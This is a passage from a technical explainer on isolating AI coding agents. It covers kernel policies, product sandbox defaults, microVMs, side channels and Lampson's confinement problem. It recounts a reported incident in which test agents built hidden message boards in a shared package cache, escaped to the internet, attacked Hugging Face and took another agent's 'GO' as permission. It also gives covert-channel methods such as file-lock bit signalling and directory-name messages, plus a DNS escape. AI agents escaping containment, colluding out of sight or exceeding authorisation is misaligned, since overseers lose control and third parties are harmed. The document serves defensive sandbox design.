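This doesn't work for `execve`, which replaces the calling process with a new program, because the supervisor would only replace itself. Sandlock instead freezes every thread and process that could alter the arguments, reads the arguments and then lets the call continue. If it can't freeze all of those threads and processes, it refuses the call. Sandlock leaves ordinary path rules to Landlock, which isn't subject to the race.

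This seems a sound answer to the manual's warning, but it makes the supervisor part of the security mechanism. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of Rust, few enough for a person to review. The evidence that it works is limited so far. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file and connecting to a forbidden host. All ten gave the results the rules required, but none tried to exploit the race.

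### Speed and limits

On an ordinary six-core workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, while Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock overall. These delays matter because agents may run dozens of short commands a minute. The database server Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs.

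The Redis result probably makes Sandlock look faster than it would be for A. Redis spends its time on connections that are already open, and the kernel handles those without the supervisor. When the supervisor had to check each message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which is still negligible next to a call to a language model. A build that opens thousands of files could be slower if Sandlock also keeps the build's changes in a separate copy, because each file operation then goes through the supervisor. Wang and Zheng don't give a figure for this.

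Sandlock refuses to start on Linux versions older than 6.12. When the Sandlock paper was written, Landlock had no rules for UDP, the protocol used for most name lookups, so the supervisor handles UDP traffic. The kernel documentation for Linux 7.2 describes such rules, so a future Sandlock could probably leave simple UDP port rules to the kernel.

Without control groups, Sandlock approximates resource limits. It adds up the memory that programs request and slows a program down by repeatedly pausing and resuming it. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for buggy programs but recommend control groups against deliberate attacks. They also say Sandlock does not protect against kernel flaws or leaks through side channels such as timing.

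### A pipeline with different rules for each stage

A single sandbox offers little protection against prompt injection if the agent's task requires private data, untrusted text and network access at once, a combination Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Sandlock lets a developer split the task into stages with separate rules and connect them with pipes, so that no stage both reads untrusted text and has network access.

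Suppose the developer wants A to read strangers' comments on a bug report and then update the issue tracker. The first stage could read the comments and output the names of the tests they mention. The second could post those names to the tracker. An injection in a comment can take over the first stage, but that stage can send anything out only through the pipe.

The pipe is the weak point because Sandlock doesn't check what passes through it. A hijacked first stage could output instructions for the second, or hide private data in its output. The second stage should therefore accept only names that exist in the test suite. If it passed the output to a language model as free text, the injected instructions could affect that model too. Most agents also use a model on someone else's servers, which a stage without network access can't call, so the harness would have to make that call from outside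 the stage.

### Protecting the agent's own configuration

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls that the company's AI Red Team considers mandatory:

- block network connections except to known destinations
- block writing outside the workspace
- block writing to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are

The last of these applies even inside the workspace. Harnesses load settings from the project's directory, and these can include *hooks* (commands that the harness runs at certain events) and the commands that start tool servers. The harness often runs both outside the sandbox. If A can edit these settings, it can add a command that the harness will later run without restrictions. Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` carry a related risk, because an injection in one will influence every later session.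 NVIDIA wants people to make such changes by hand, and would not let an agent make them even with a user's approval.

On the example host, read-only mounts can protect these files. The launcher should also mount `.git` on top of itself as a separate writable mount. Otherwise A could rename the directory, along with the protected hooks inside it, and put its own hooks in a new `.git`. A read-only mount of a single file, such as `AGENTS.md`, has the weakness described earlier, so the launcher should rebuild A's view whenever the developer edits that file on the host.

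NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but doesn't treat this as mandatory. That seems too lenient for a machine with an SSH key on it. Network rules make it harder to send the key away, but agent A could still copy it into a commit that the developer later publishes.

### Agent A's rule set

The following policy combines these mechanisms for A. The notation is informal, and the launcher would translate it into mounts and system calls.

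```
[files]
account       agent-a
view          A's mount table
read-only     AGENTS.md, .git/hooks, .git/config, harness settings

[landlock]
read, run          /usr
read               /etc, /var/cache/pkg,
                   /srv/specs/login.json, /srv/fixtures/users.json
read, write        /dev, /proc
read, write, run   /srv/a/repo, /tmp
connect            TCP port 3128 (proxy)
signals, sockets   A's own processes only
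namespaces         no new ones
privilege flags    none

[seccomp]
deny          mount, umount2, pivot_root, setns, ptrace, bpf,
              init_module, finit_module, kexec_load, keyctl

[control group]
memory        8 GB
processor     4 cores
processes     512

[environment]
pass          PATH, HOME, LANG
```

The last line removes `DEPLOY_TOKEN`. Agent A also gets its own network namespace, whose only exit is a proxy that allows connections to the package index and the model provider. A later section covers the proxy and the key A needs to use the model.

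Three commands show how the policy works:

| Command | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `pytest tests/auth` | Runs | A can read Python and both test files, and write results to the repository |
| `pip install --find-links /var/cache/pkg requests` | Installs into the project's virtual environment | A can read the cache, download from the index and write to the repository |
| `cat /home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519` | "No such file or directory" | The path doesn't exist in A's view |

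The same rules apply to all the code that the test run loads. A tampered test that tries to start endless copies of itself fails after 512 processes, and the proxy blocks any attempt to contact an unknown server. The test can still print the notice about a new signing key, though, and the policy would let A write that key into `src/auth/keys.py`.

The package install works only because the virtual environment is inside the repository. Installing into `/usr` would fail, and so would saving the download to the shared cache. Any script the package runs during installation inherits A's restrictions. If the script adds a line to a shell startup file, the line ends up in A's temporary home directory, where the developer's shell never reads it.

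The SSH key has more than one layer of protection. If the launcher mounted `/home/dev` by mistake, Landlock would block A from opening the key, and A would see "Permission denied". If Landlock also failed, file permissions would still stop `agent-a` from reading a file that belongs to `dev`. The seccomp filter doesn't protect the key, because `cat` makes the same system calls for every file.

Debuggers that rely on `ptrace` won't work under this policy. Neither will the Linux sandboxes built into Claude Code and Codex, because they need to create their own namespaces. The developer would have to turn those sandboxes off and rely on the outer policy, or allow user namespaces, which would let A reach more of the kernel's code.

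### What products enforce by default

Most developers will use whatever sandbox comes with their tools. The defaults differ considerably:

| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenShell on Red Hat | Windows (MXC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On | On | Developer adds it |
| Reading | Almost the whole computer | Most of the computer | Listed paths | Developer decides |
| Writing | Working and temporary directories | Workspace and temporary directories | `/sandbox` and `/tmp` | Developer decides |
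| Network | No hosts until approved | Off | No outbound access until a rule allows it | Developer decides |
| Agent's configuration | Read-only | Read-only | Someone outside approves new network rules | Developer decides |

The entries for Claude Code apply when its sandbox is on. According to Anthropic, the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, while the file tools, hooks and local tool servers run outside it. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a program that builds mount tables and other namespaces without root. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost everything, including the SSH key, so users have to list the credentials they want to protect.

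Two of its other defaults favour convenience over safety. If the sandbox can't start, for example if bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can retry it outside, normally only with the user's approval, but a standing rule that allows `curl` also counts as approval to run `curl` unsandboxed. Anyone who leaves an agent unattended should change both defaults by setting `failIfUnavailable` to true and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false.

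Claude Code prevents the commands it runs from writing to its settings, hooks or tool server list, or to shell startup files and Git hooks in the project. No setting can exempt an individual path. On Linux, it also protects files that don't exist yet by putting empty read-only files in their place while a command runs. If the session is killed before it can clean up, these empty files remain and can stop later sessions from saving settings.

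Codex has stricter defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that commands have no network access and can write only to the workspace and temporary directories unless the user approves more. On Linux, bubblewrap and a seccomp filter enforce these limits. Codex makes `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only, so even `git commit` needs approval, whereas Claude Code protects only Git's hooks and settings. Neither company's list of protected files includes the project's main instruction file, `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, although NVIDIA's guidance would.

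A strict default only helps if users keep it. Course slides from UT Austin have students turn on network access because package installs fail without it. According to OpenAI, users who turn it on give commands unrestricted outbound access unless they also enable a separate proxy to limit the destinations. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company requires the sandbox for its own staff, allows expected destinations and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones.

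Codex also had weak limits on reading. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned in April 2026 that it could read almost anything on the computer, regardless of its configuration. Newer permission profiles, still in beta, are meant to fix this. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* denies reading everywhere except the workspace and a minimal set of system files, which is close to the policy for A. Like Claude Code's sandbox, these profiles don't cover tool servers.

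Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which offers two kinds of isolation on Windows. Process isolation restricts the files and network domains that generated code can reach, and GitHub's Copilot CLI already uses it. Session isolation runs the agent under a separate user account with its own desktop and clipboard, much like giving A the account `agent-a`. The announcement doesn't set out a default policy, so an MXC agent's safety will depend on the limits its developer chooses.

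OpenShell, an open-source sandbox from NVIDIA and several partners, comes closest to the policy for A. Red Hat includes it as a developer preview in OpenShift AI, where Landlock, seccomp and a network namespace enforce its rules. When OpenShell refuses a connection, the agent receives an error message that identifies the missing rule. The agent can then propose a narrow new rule, which a developer outside the sandbox accepts or rejects. This makes good use of a learned agent's ability to read error messages, as long as the reviewer doesn't approve proposals out of habit. An optional mode approves a proposal without human review if it passes four automatic checks, including one for whether the rule would let a program send credentials somewhere new.

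Red Hat's announcement claims that attackers can't bypass controls in the kernel by manipulating the agent, but this holds only while the kernel itself is secure. In July 2026 Red Hat published a test of two attacks on OpenShell. OpenShell's proxy blocked an attempt to send secrets to an outside server, but an exploit for a known Linux flaw compromised the host, because OpenShell and the agent shared the host's kernel.

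## Deciding how much of the kernel agents share

Agent A's policy depends on the Linux kernel, which also runs agent B and everything else on the host. If A's code exploits a flaw in that kernel, as in Red Hat's test of OpenShell, it can get past the mount table, Landlock and the seccomp filter all at once. The developer can reduce the risk by letting A reach less of the host's kernel or by giving A its own kernel. Neither helps against an attack that uses A's legitimate access, such as the one with the planted signing key.

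### What has to fail before A reaches B

| Arrangement | Kernel that A's code calls | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processes | The host's | A's rules, or the host kernel |
| Containers | The host's | The container's settings, the software that starts it, or the host kernel |
| gVisor | gVisor's own, which runs as an ordinary process | gVisor's kernel, and then the host kernel |
| MicroVM | Its own Linux kernel | The host kernel's code for virtual machines, or the program that runs the microVM and then the host kernel |
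| Separate machine | Its own Linux kernel | Something on B's machine that accepts network connections |

A *container* combines namespaces, control groups and usually a seccomp filter with an *image*, a packaged file system holding the programs the container needs. The policy for A already includes everything except the image, so moving A into an ordinary container would change little. The table also applies only if the agents share no services, because an attack could get past any of these boundaries through a shared service.

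### Following one file read to the disk

Suppose A runs a test that reads `/srv/a/repo/src/auth/login.py`, which isn't in memory yet. If A is an ordinary process, the test makes a system call, the host kernel's file system code works out which disk blocks hold the file, and its disk driver fetches them. For A to stay isolated, all of this code has to be correct, along with the kernel code behind every other system call that A's filter allows.

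In a container, the read takes the same route, often with an overlay file system on top. Docker and runc, the program that sets up the namespaces, must also work correctly before the test starts. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products and found that one, Daytona, always starts its containers in Docker's "privileged" mode. This turns off Docker's usual seccomp filter, and users can't turn the filter back on without changing Daytona's source code.

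gVisor puts a second kernel between the test and the host. Its main part, the *Sentry*, implements Linux system calls itself, and a helper process called the *Gofer* manages the files:

1. gVisor intercepts the test's system call and hands it to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry opens the file relative to a directory descriptor that it received from the Gofer.
3. The Sentry makes its own `read` call to the host kernel, which fetches the data from the disk.

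Isolation depends on the Sentry, the Gofer and part of the host kernel being correct. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that the test can't directly choose the arguments that the host kernel receives. The Sentry also runs under a seccomp filter, which allowed 84 system calls when Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked it. The Gofer hands over descriptors only for directories that the sandbox may use, much as a parent process would under Capsicum. gVisor's *Filesystem* describes a stricter setting that moves file operations from the Sentry to the Gofer, which is somewhat slower.

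A *microVM* runs a complete Linux kernel, the *guest* kernel, on virtual hardware. Firecracker, which AWS developed, is a program that provides this hardware:

1. The test calls the guest kernel, which works out which blocks of its virtual disk hold the file.
2. The guest kernel requests these blocks. The request passes through KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines, to Firecracker.
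3. Firecracker reads the matching part of a disk image, which is one large file on the host.

Even if A takes over the guest kernel completely, it is still inside the microVM. To keep it there, KVM, Firecracker and the host kernel code that Firecracker uses must be correct. *Firecracker* (2020) reports that the program has about 50,000 lines of Rust. Firecracker provides few virtual devices. An early version that LWN described had a disk, a network card and a keyboard controller with a single key, for requesting a reset.

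Because Firecracker provides a disk rather than a shared directory, the launcher has to copy A's repository into the image and copy the changes back. The developer can review the changes before they are copied back, as with an overlay, but the developer and A can't work on the same files at once. *ClawLess* (2026) objects more generally that the hardware boundary hinders agents whose tasks involve the host. Other virtual machines can share a directory, as Anthropic's Claude Cowork does with a folder the user picks. Isolation then also depends on the code that shares the folder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that this code must resolve symbolic links before it checks a path, or a link could lead out of the folder.

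If A runs on a separate machine, that machine's kernel reads A's files from its own disk, without running any code on B's machine. The developer has to buy or rent the extra machine, keep it updated and copy the project to it.

### Why a smaller boundary is not always safer

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran the same two workloads in all five products, a simple `echo` test and a Python program that loads data-analysis libraries, and counted the different system calls that reached the host kernel. For the Python program, the count was 62 for the container, 41 for gVisor, 13 for Firecracker, and 8 and 25 for the other two microVM products. These counts indicate how much of the host's code a workload touches, which is only loosely related to how many exploitable flaws that code contains. gVisor's developers, who have an obvious interest in saying so, correctly point out that code imitating a hardware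 device can be more complicated than a simple system call, so using virtualization hardware doesn't by itself make a system safer.

Maintenance can matter more than design. In May 2026, the microVM product e2b hadn't updated the Firecracker version in its default self-hosting setup for 399 days. Firecracker's developers had released a fix for a possible escape 44 days earlier, but the setup lacked it. Daytona's default installation had current fixes, despite its weaker settings. Of the five products' engines, only gVisor had a public system for continuous *fuzzing*, which feeds software random input to find bugs. Another engine, libkrun, had no published flaws, but it had no fuzzing either, so its clean record is weak evidence of safety.

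A well-maintained microVM fairly clearly isolates an agent better than an ordinary container does, but it is harder to say whether it also beats a strict kernel policy like A's. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS, leaves the comparison with Apple's policy-based sandbox open because the answer depends on the threat. A microVM is better against kernel exploits, but a good file policy works just as well against an agent that reads the wrong file and is easier to combine with the developer's own tools.

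### What starting a sandbox costs

The paper on Sandlock includes start-up times for five kinds of sandbox. If the launcher creates a new sandbox for every command, a task with 40 short commands costs 40 times the start-up time:

| Sandbox | One start | 40 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | about 6 ms | 0.24 s |
| firejail or bubblewrap | about 30 ms | 1.2 s |
| Firecracker | about 100 ms | 4 s |
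| gVisor | about 200 ms | 8 s |
| Docker without root | about 300 ms | 12 s |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who built Sandlock. Their paper describes experiments only with Sandlock and Docker, so the three figures in between are less certain. The Firecracker figure looks reasonable, since AWS reports less than 125 milliseconds on a large server, and *Tracekit Box* (2026), which runs each agent job in its own Firecracker microVM, reports the low hundreds of milliseconds.

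These delays are shorter than the time an agent spends waiting for its model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents running in gVisor at a healthcare company, puts a model's reply time at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. If A needs one reply per command, 40 replies take 20 to 120 seconds. Firecracker would add 3% to 20% to that time, and Docker 10% to 60%.

The launcher can also start one sandbox and keep it for the whole task, which reduces the delay to at most 0.3 seconds. This suits most coding work, since one command often installs a package that the next one needs. Starting a new sandbox for each command is worth the delay when the commands shouldn't affect each other, for example when A unpacks files from several strangers. It also ends any process that an earlier command left running.

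Where start-up time matters, the launcher can restore a *snapshot*, a saved copy of a microVM that has already booted. *Aquifer* (2026) calls this the main way to shorten microVM starts. The launcher should take the snapshot before loading any keys, so that they aren't copied into every microVM restored from it.

MicroVMs have other drawbacks that the table leaves out. AWS says Firecracker needs less than 5 MiB of memory per microVM, but this doesn't include memory for the guest kernel and its programs. Two guests may also each keep a copy of the same file in memory. When Claude Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the harness out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so a company that depends on such monitoring would have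 to collect logs from the guest instead.

### What agents on one machine still share

Separate kernels can still leak information to each other if they run on the same processor. A processor keeps recently used data in a *cache*, a small memory that is much faster than the main one. A program can use this to learn what another program is doing:

1. A's program fills part of the cache with its own data.
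2. B runs, and its data replaces some of A's.
3. A's program reads its data again and measures how long each read takes. The slow reads show which parts of the cache B used.

More powerful attacks exploit the way a processor runs some instructions early, before it has determined whether they are needed. If they aren't, it discards the results, but the work can still leave traces in the cache, including traces of data that the program wasn't allowed to read.

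Researchers have demonstrated such leaks between virtual machines. *Rain* (2026) combined a processor flaw discovered in 2018 with a second weakness, harmless by itself, to steal a web server's encryption key from another virtual machine on a commercial cloud. The attack took 15 hours on average. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) tested processors systematically for 88 machine-days and found four new leaks. One of them let a virtual machine on an AMD processor infer data that another virtual machine had recently used. The VMScape attack lets a virtual machine read data from the host. SecurityWeek reports that it works on all of AMD's Zen processors and some older Intel ones. Linux Journal's *VMScape* gives a speed of about 32 bytes per second and describes the Linux patches against the attack.

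Other leaks reveal what a program is doing without revealing its data. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) trained a neural network to recognise programs from changes in the processor's speed, including when they ran inside Firecracker. Another leak comes from the host's *page cache*, where the kernel keeps recently read files in memory, so a file that someone has just read loads faster the next time. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) measured this timing signal in Docker, gVisor, Firecracker and other systems. Stronger isolation weakened the signal, but the leak depended on whether the sandboxes shared stored files. The paper did not carry out a complete attack. On the example host, both agents read `/usr` and the package cache, so A might learn which packages B has just installed.

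Graphics processors raise similar concerns when several customers take turns using one. Alex Zenla, founder and chief technology officer of the security company Edera, told LinuxInsider that graphics processors are a decade behind ordinary processors in isolation. Zenla mainly argues that their drivers are large and often closed to inspection, and that they run with the kernel's full privileges. That is a good reason for caution, but Zenla doesn't describe a leak between customers in the interview, and Edera sells a product that isolates graphics processors.

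Agents that use a local model don't need direct access to the graphics processor. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, put three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and gave the graphics processors only to a fourth sandbox, which runs the model server. The agents then share the server's cache. Many model servers keep their intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, which makes the reply faster. If the server reuses agent B's results for agent A, A could send a guess at the start of B's prompt and infer from a fast reply that the guess was right. Perot and Chen don't test for this leak, but it follows from how such a cache works.

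A separate kernel does little about most of these leaks:

| Shared part | Does a separate kernel stop the leak? | What does |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cache and working ahead | No | Patches for known flaws, separate processor cores for some attacks, or a separate machine |
| Processor speed | No | A separate machine |
| Host's page cache | Only if the agents' disks share no stored files | Separate disk images |
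| Graphics processor | Not reliably | One processor per agent, or access only through a model server |
| Model server's cache | No | A separate cache or server for each agent |

gVisor likewise says that it generally doesn't protect against hardware leaks and relies on the host for this. One host setting that helps is turning off *simultaneous multithreading*, which lets two programs run on one processor core at the same time and share its cache. Flatcar, a Linux distribution for servers, recommends this on affected Intel processors if the host runs untrusted code outside a virtual machine, or runs untrusted virtual machines without another protection. The kernel option `mitigations=auto,nosmt` turns it off only where a known flaw requires it, so it doesn't help against flaws that nobody has found yet.

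The developer of the example host probably only needs to install updates. Both agents work for the same person, and an attacker who controls A would have much easier ways to reach B's secrets than measuring a cache for hours. A cloud provider that runs strangers' agents next to each other has much more reason to worry.

### Whether a virtual machine can hold a capable agent

A learned agent might look for a kernel exploit itself, even without malicious instructions, though sandbox designers have usually assumed that an exploit has to come from a human attacker. Anthropic reports that its models have sometimes left a sandbox to complete a task. In 2026 tests, agents skilled at hacking could escape from containers and ordinary virtual machines, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) and InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes* (2026).

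Experts disagree about what to conclude from this. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, says that a virtual machine won't contain an agent. He quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which considers a standard virtual machine insufficient because too much of its code is open to attack. *MID-021*, from the research organisation MITRE, similarly advises operators of virtual machines in general to minimise what a guest can reach, because an attacker who controls the guest can try to exploit every virtual device and service the host offers it.

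Others blame the way people set up and maintain their sandboxes. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, argues that many sandboxes are easy to escape because they are badly built. The container tests support this view, because every successful escape relied on a known configuration mistake or a published flaw. InfoQ also treats the escapes from virtual machines as a maintenance problem and calls for faster patching.

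The TechRadar article is weaker evidence. It is about a different incident, in which two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to the article, they got out through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, so better settings might not have stopped them. In its public description, OpenAI also didn't specify what kind of isolation it had used, so we can learn little about virtual machines from the incident.

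Many of the participants have something to sell. Trail of Bits offers security reviews, Coder sells environments for running coding agents, and Edera sells isolation based on virtual machines. Anthropic's experience is useful, but it is describing its own products. It says that their virtual machines, gVisor and seccomp filters have been dependable and that the part that failed was a proxy it wrote itself.

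The two positions overlap, because removing unnecessary virtual devices is a configuration change that also shrinks the code open to attack. The two sides still disagree about whether a small, fully updated virtual machine would be enough. An independent experiment could settle this by giving the same agents the same amount of time in three environments: a virtual machine with default settings, the same machine with every update and no unnecessary devices, and a microVM. For each escape, the researchers would record whether the agent exploited a configuration mistake, a flaw with an available fix or an unknown flaw.

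If the escapes stopped in the second environment, poor configuration and maintenance would be the better explanation. If agents kept finding unknown flaws there, Trail of Bits would be right, and the microVM results would show how much a smaller design helps. According to InfoQ's summary, Firecracker provided some containment but vulnerabilities remained, which suggests that a smaller design helps but isn't enough on its own. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment as models improve.

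For now, the developer can choose according to the agent and the code it runs. If A works on the developer's own code under supervision, the kernel policy is probably enough. If A runs strangers' code unattended, a separate microVM for each agent is worth the few seconds it adds, as long as someone keeps Firecracker and the host kernel up to date. An agent whose job is to find and exploit security flaws belongs on a separate machine that holds no valuable data or credentials and has no open route to the developer's other systems.

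## Separating agents that share services, credentials and a network

Agents A and B can affect each other if they share a package service, a credential or a network, even when they run on separate virtual machines or computers. They can exchange data through any place where one can write and the other can read. A service with more access than the agents have may also let them reach places they can't reach directly.

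### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even if the operating system keeps the program away from the customer's other files, the program could still pass the data to the program's owner. Preventing this is the *confinement problem*. Lampson noted that a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a malfunction, which leaves wrong output.

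Lampson grouped the possible leaks by the route the data takes:

- A *storage channel* is storage that the confined program can write to and another program can read, immediately or later. Files are the obvious example.
- A *legitimate channel* is an output the program needs for its job, such as the bill it sends. The amount on the bill could encode a few bits of the customer's data.
- A *covert channel* isn't meant to carry information at all. A program could alternate between heavy computing and idling, for example, while another program measures how much the machine slows down. The hardware timing leaks in the previous section are also covert channels.

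(Many later writers use "covert channel" for storage channels too.)

Storage channels can be hard to spot. In one of Lampson's examples, the program may only read certain files, but the system locks a file while someone has it open. Linux has a similar feature in `flock`, which can lock a file even if the caller may only read it. A and B could use three files in the read-only package cache to send one bit at a time, with a locked file meaning 1 and an unlocked file meaning 0:

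1. A locks or unlocks the "data" file to set the bit, then locks the "ready" file.
2. B finds "ready" locked, checks "data" and locks the "received" file.
3. A finds "received" locked and unlocks "ready".
4. B unlocks "received", and A can send the next bit.

A confined program would be safest if it never called any other program, but Lampson rejected this rule as impractical because even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak information. For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson instead proposed *masking*, in which the caller decides what the program puts into the channel. For example, the caller could calculate the bill for using the program, and the program could only accept or refuse it.

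According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded in 1975 that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow them down unreasonably. One proposed defense gives each program a clock that depends only on its own activity, but this doesn't help if the program can find out the time elsewhere. Lampson suggested limiting how much data a covert channel can carry as a less demanding alternative to closing it. The developer of the example host should start with storage channels, because they are faster and more reliable than most covert channels and can be closed with less loss of efficiency.

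### Messages in a directory listing

Suppose the developer had left `/var/cache/pkg` writable for both agents. A can't open B's repository and B can't open A's, but A can run this:

```
$ mkdir "/var/cache/pkg/agent-a needs the users.json schema, reply here"
```

Agent A can send agent B a message by creating an empty directory in a shared package cache, with the message as the directory's name. B sees the message the next time it lists the cache. A scanner that checks packages for malware or secrets has nothing to scan, because the directory is empty. Removing B's access to the directory wouldn't help, because the name is stored in the parent directory. Linux allows names of up to 255 bytes, enough for a sentence or a password, and A can spread a longer message over several directories.

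Before two ordinary programs can communicate, somebody has to write a sender and a receiver that use the same encoding. Learned agents don't need this preparation, because one can understand a plain sentence from another.

Mounting the cache read-only prevents A from creating directories, but the service that adds new packages can reopen the channel. Many package services download whatever a client requests and keep a copy for everyone, so if A requests a package, its name appears in B's listing. Even a service that accepts only real package names lets A choose among them. With 1,000 obscure packages that aren't in the cache yet, A can send up to 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, by requesting some and not others. Each package can carry a bit only once, because it stays in the cache after A requests it.

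### Why an allowlist entry is a grant of authority

Lampson also gave the rule that if a confined program calls a program the customer doesn't trust, the called program must be confined too. Otherwise it could pass on the data.

The same reasoning applies to network access. An *allowlist* names the destinations that a sandbox may contact. According to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), people usually judge each entry by what data could leave through it and overlook what the destination can reach. An agent that takes over an allowed service also gains that service's access. The inventory's graph was designed to find this *transitive reach*, the access an agent has through other programs. Each new allowlist entry adds another program to the graph, along with everything that program can reach.

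An entry can give agent A more than the developer intended even if the service has no flaws:

| Allowed destination | Intended use | What else A may be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Package service | Download packages | Leave messages for B, or make the service contact other addresses |
| Model provider | Send prompts | Upload files to any account whose key A has |
| Issue tracker | Search issues | Post text that B or strangers will read, or trigger automatic jobs |

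The developer should therefore treat an allowlist entry as a grant of authority and check it as carefully as a new mount.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, mentioned in the previous section, began with agents that shared a package service. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden value. The agents ran in containers without direct internet access, but they could install packages through Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted internally. According to OpenAI's technical report, many workloads used the same Artifactory credential, although most agents were supposed to work separately.

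The trouble began during training in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the service as a message board. The shared credential let them write files, so they could do this without a security flaw. By late May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory.

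In early July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the routes it knew agents had exploited. Within three days, agents had made a new message board out of directory names. They also used previously unknown flaws to reach the internet again.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents first noticed each other because Artifactory's cache showed what others had downloaded. Creating the directories required only the permissions needed to install packages.

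Removing the shared credential didn't stop the communication, because the agents could still create names that others could see. Separate credentials would have shown who wrote each message, but wouldn't on their own have closed the storage channel.

Storage channels also work between agents that never run at the same time. On July 19, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the cache. They used the keys to regain administrator access to Artifactory.

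The messages affected what agents did as well as what they knew. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents read the board and declined to take part. The agents that joined were often stuck. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these.

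Agents A and B are much less likely to attack a package service than the agents in OpenAI's test of hacking skills, which ran without the safeguards in its products. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. But leaving a note in a shared directory takes no hacking skill, and a coding agent could do so just to remember something.

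### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI required every workload in this research environment to run in a microVM and at first blocked all outbound connections. It also cut off access to Artifactory and later removed the service from the environment. Its longer-term changes to isolation, as OpenAI describes them, are:

- High-risk or untrusted code from models has to run in virtual-machine sandboxes, which restrict access to the underlying host.
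- Two independent layers control these workloads' network access, one at the sandbox and the other at the cluster of machines it runs on.
- Workloads may contact only approved destinations, and OpenAI also limits indirect routes through shared services, cloud systems and private network links. High-risk workloads may not have internet access even indirectly, though some can use a service that provides stored web pages.
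- Network gateways and separate firewalls enforce these limits. Further controls stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network rules or creating new routes out.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces the supporting services that workloads can still reach.
- Several independent systems watch for attempts to get around the network rules.

The rules for supporting services address the incident most directly. Putting each agent in its own microVM wouldn't have prevented the message board if all the microVMs had still used the same Artifactory.

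OpenAI later went further and removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents now browse a stored copy of web content and can communicate only with authorised agents. The environment still has some outside connections, which OpenAI needs to run and monitor its experiments.

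Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that on September 20 an agent reached a public chatbot through a network route that OpenAI had missed. The agent had to identify the author of a blog post, but its search tool returned nothing useful. It found that the environment's name resolver, the service that turns names like `example.com` into addresses, forwarded requests to the outside, and it used these lookups to send questions to the chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and someone ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers and limited lookups to approved domains and record types.

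OpenAI also had teams of agents attack the new system. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while evading its monitors. The agents did find ways out of virtual machines and exchanged messages through the timing of a processor's cache, a covert channel that separate network rules can't close.

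OpenAI reports that these changes caused significant costs and delays to its research, and in August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The developer of the example host can apply the same ideas with much less work.

### Repairing the example host

A and B already have separate accounts on the host, but if they use the same token, their requests look the same to the issue tracker and the model provider. The developer should create a token for each agent at each service, with only the permissions that agent needs. A's token for the issue tracker could then allow searching but not deleting. Separate tokens also show which agent made a request and let the developer cancel one token without stopping the other agent.

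For packages, the developer can set up a *mirror*, a local copy of selected packages from the public index. A separate program fills it with the versions that both projects need, and the agents can only download from it. The mirror must not fetch packages when an agent asks for them, or requests from A would again change what B sees. GitLab recommends four precautions for package services:

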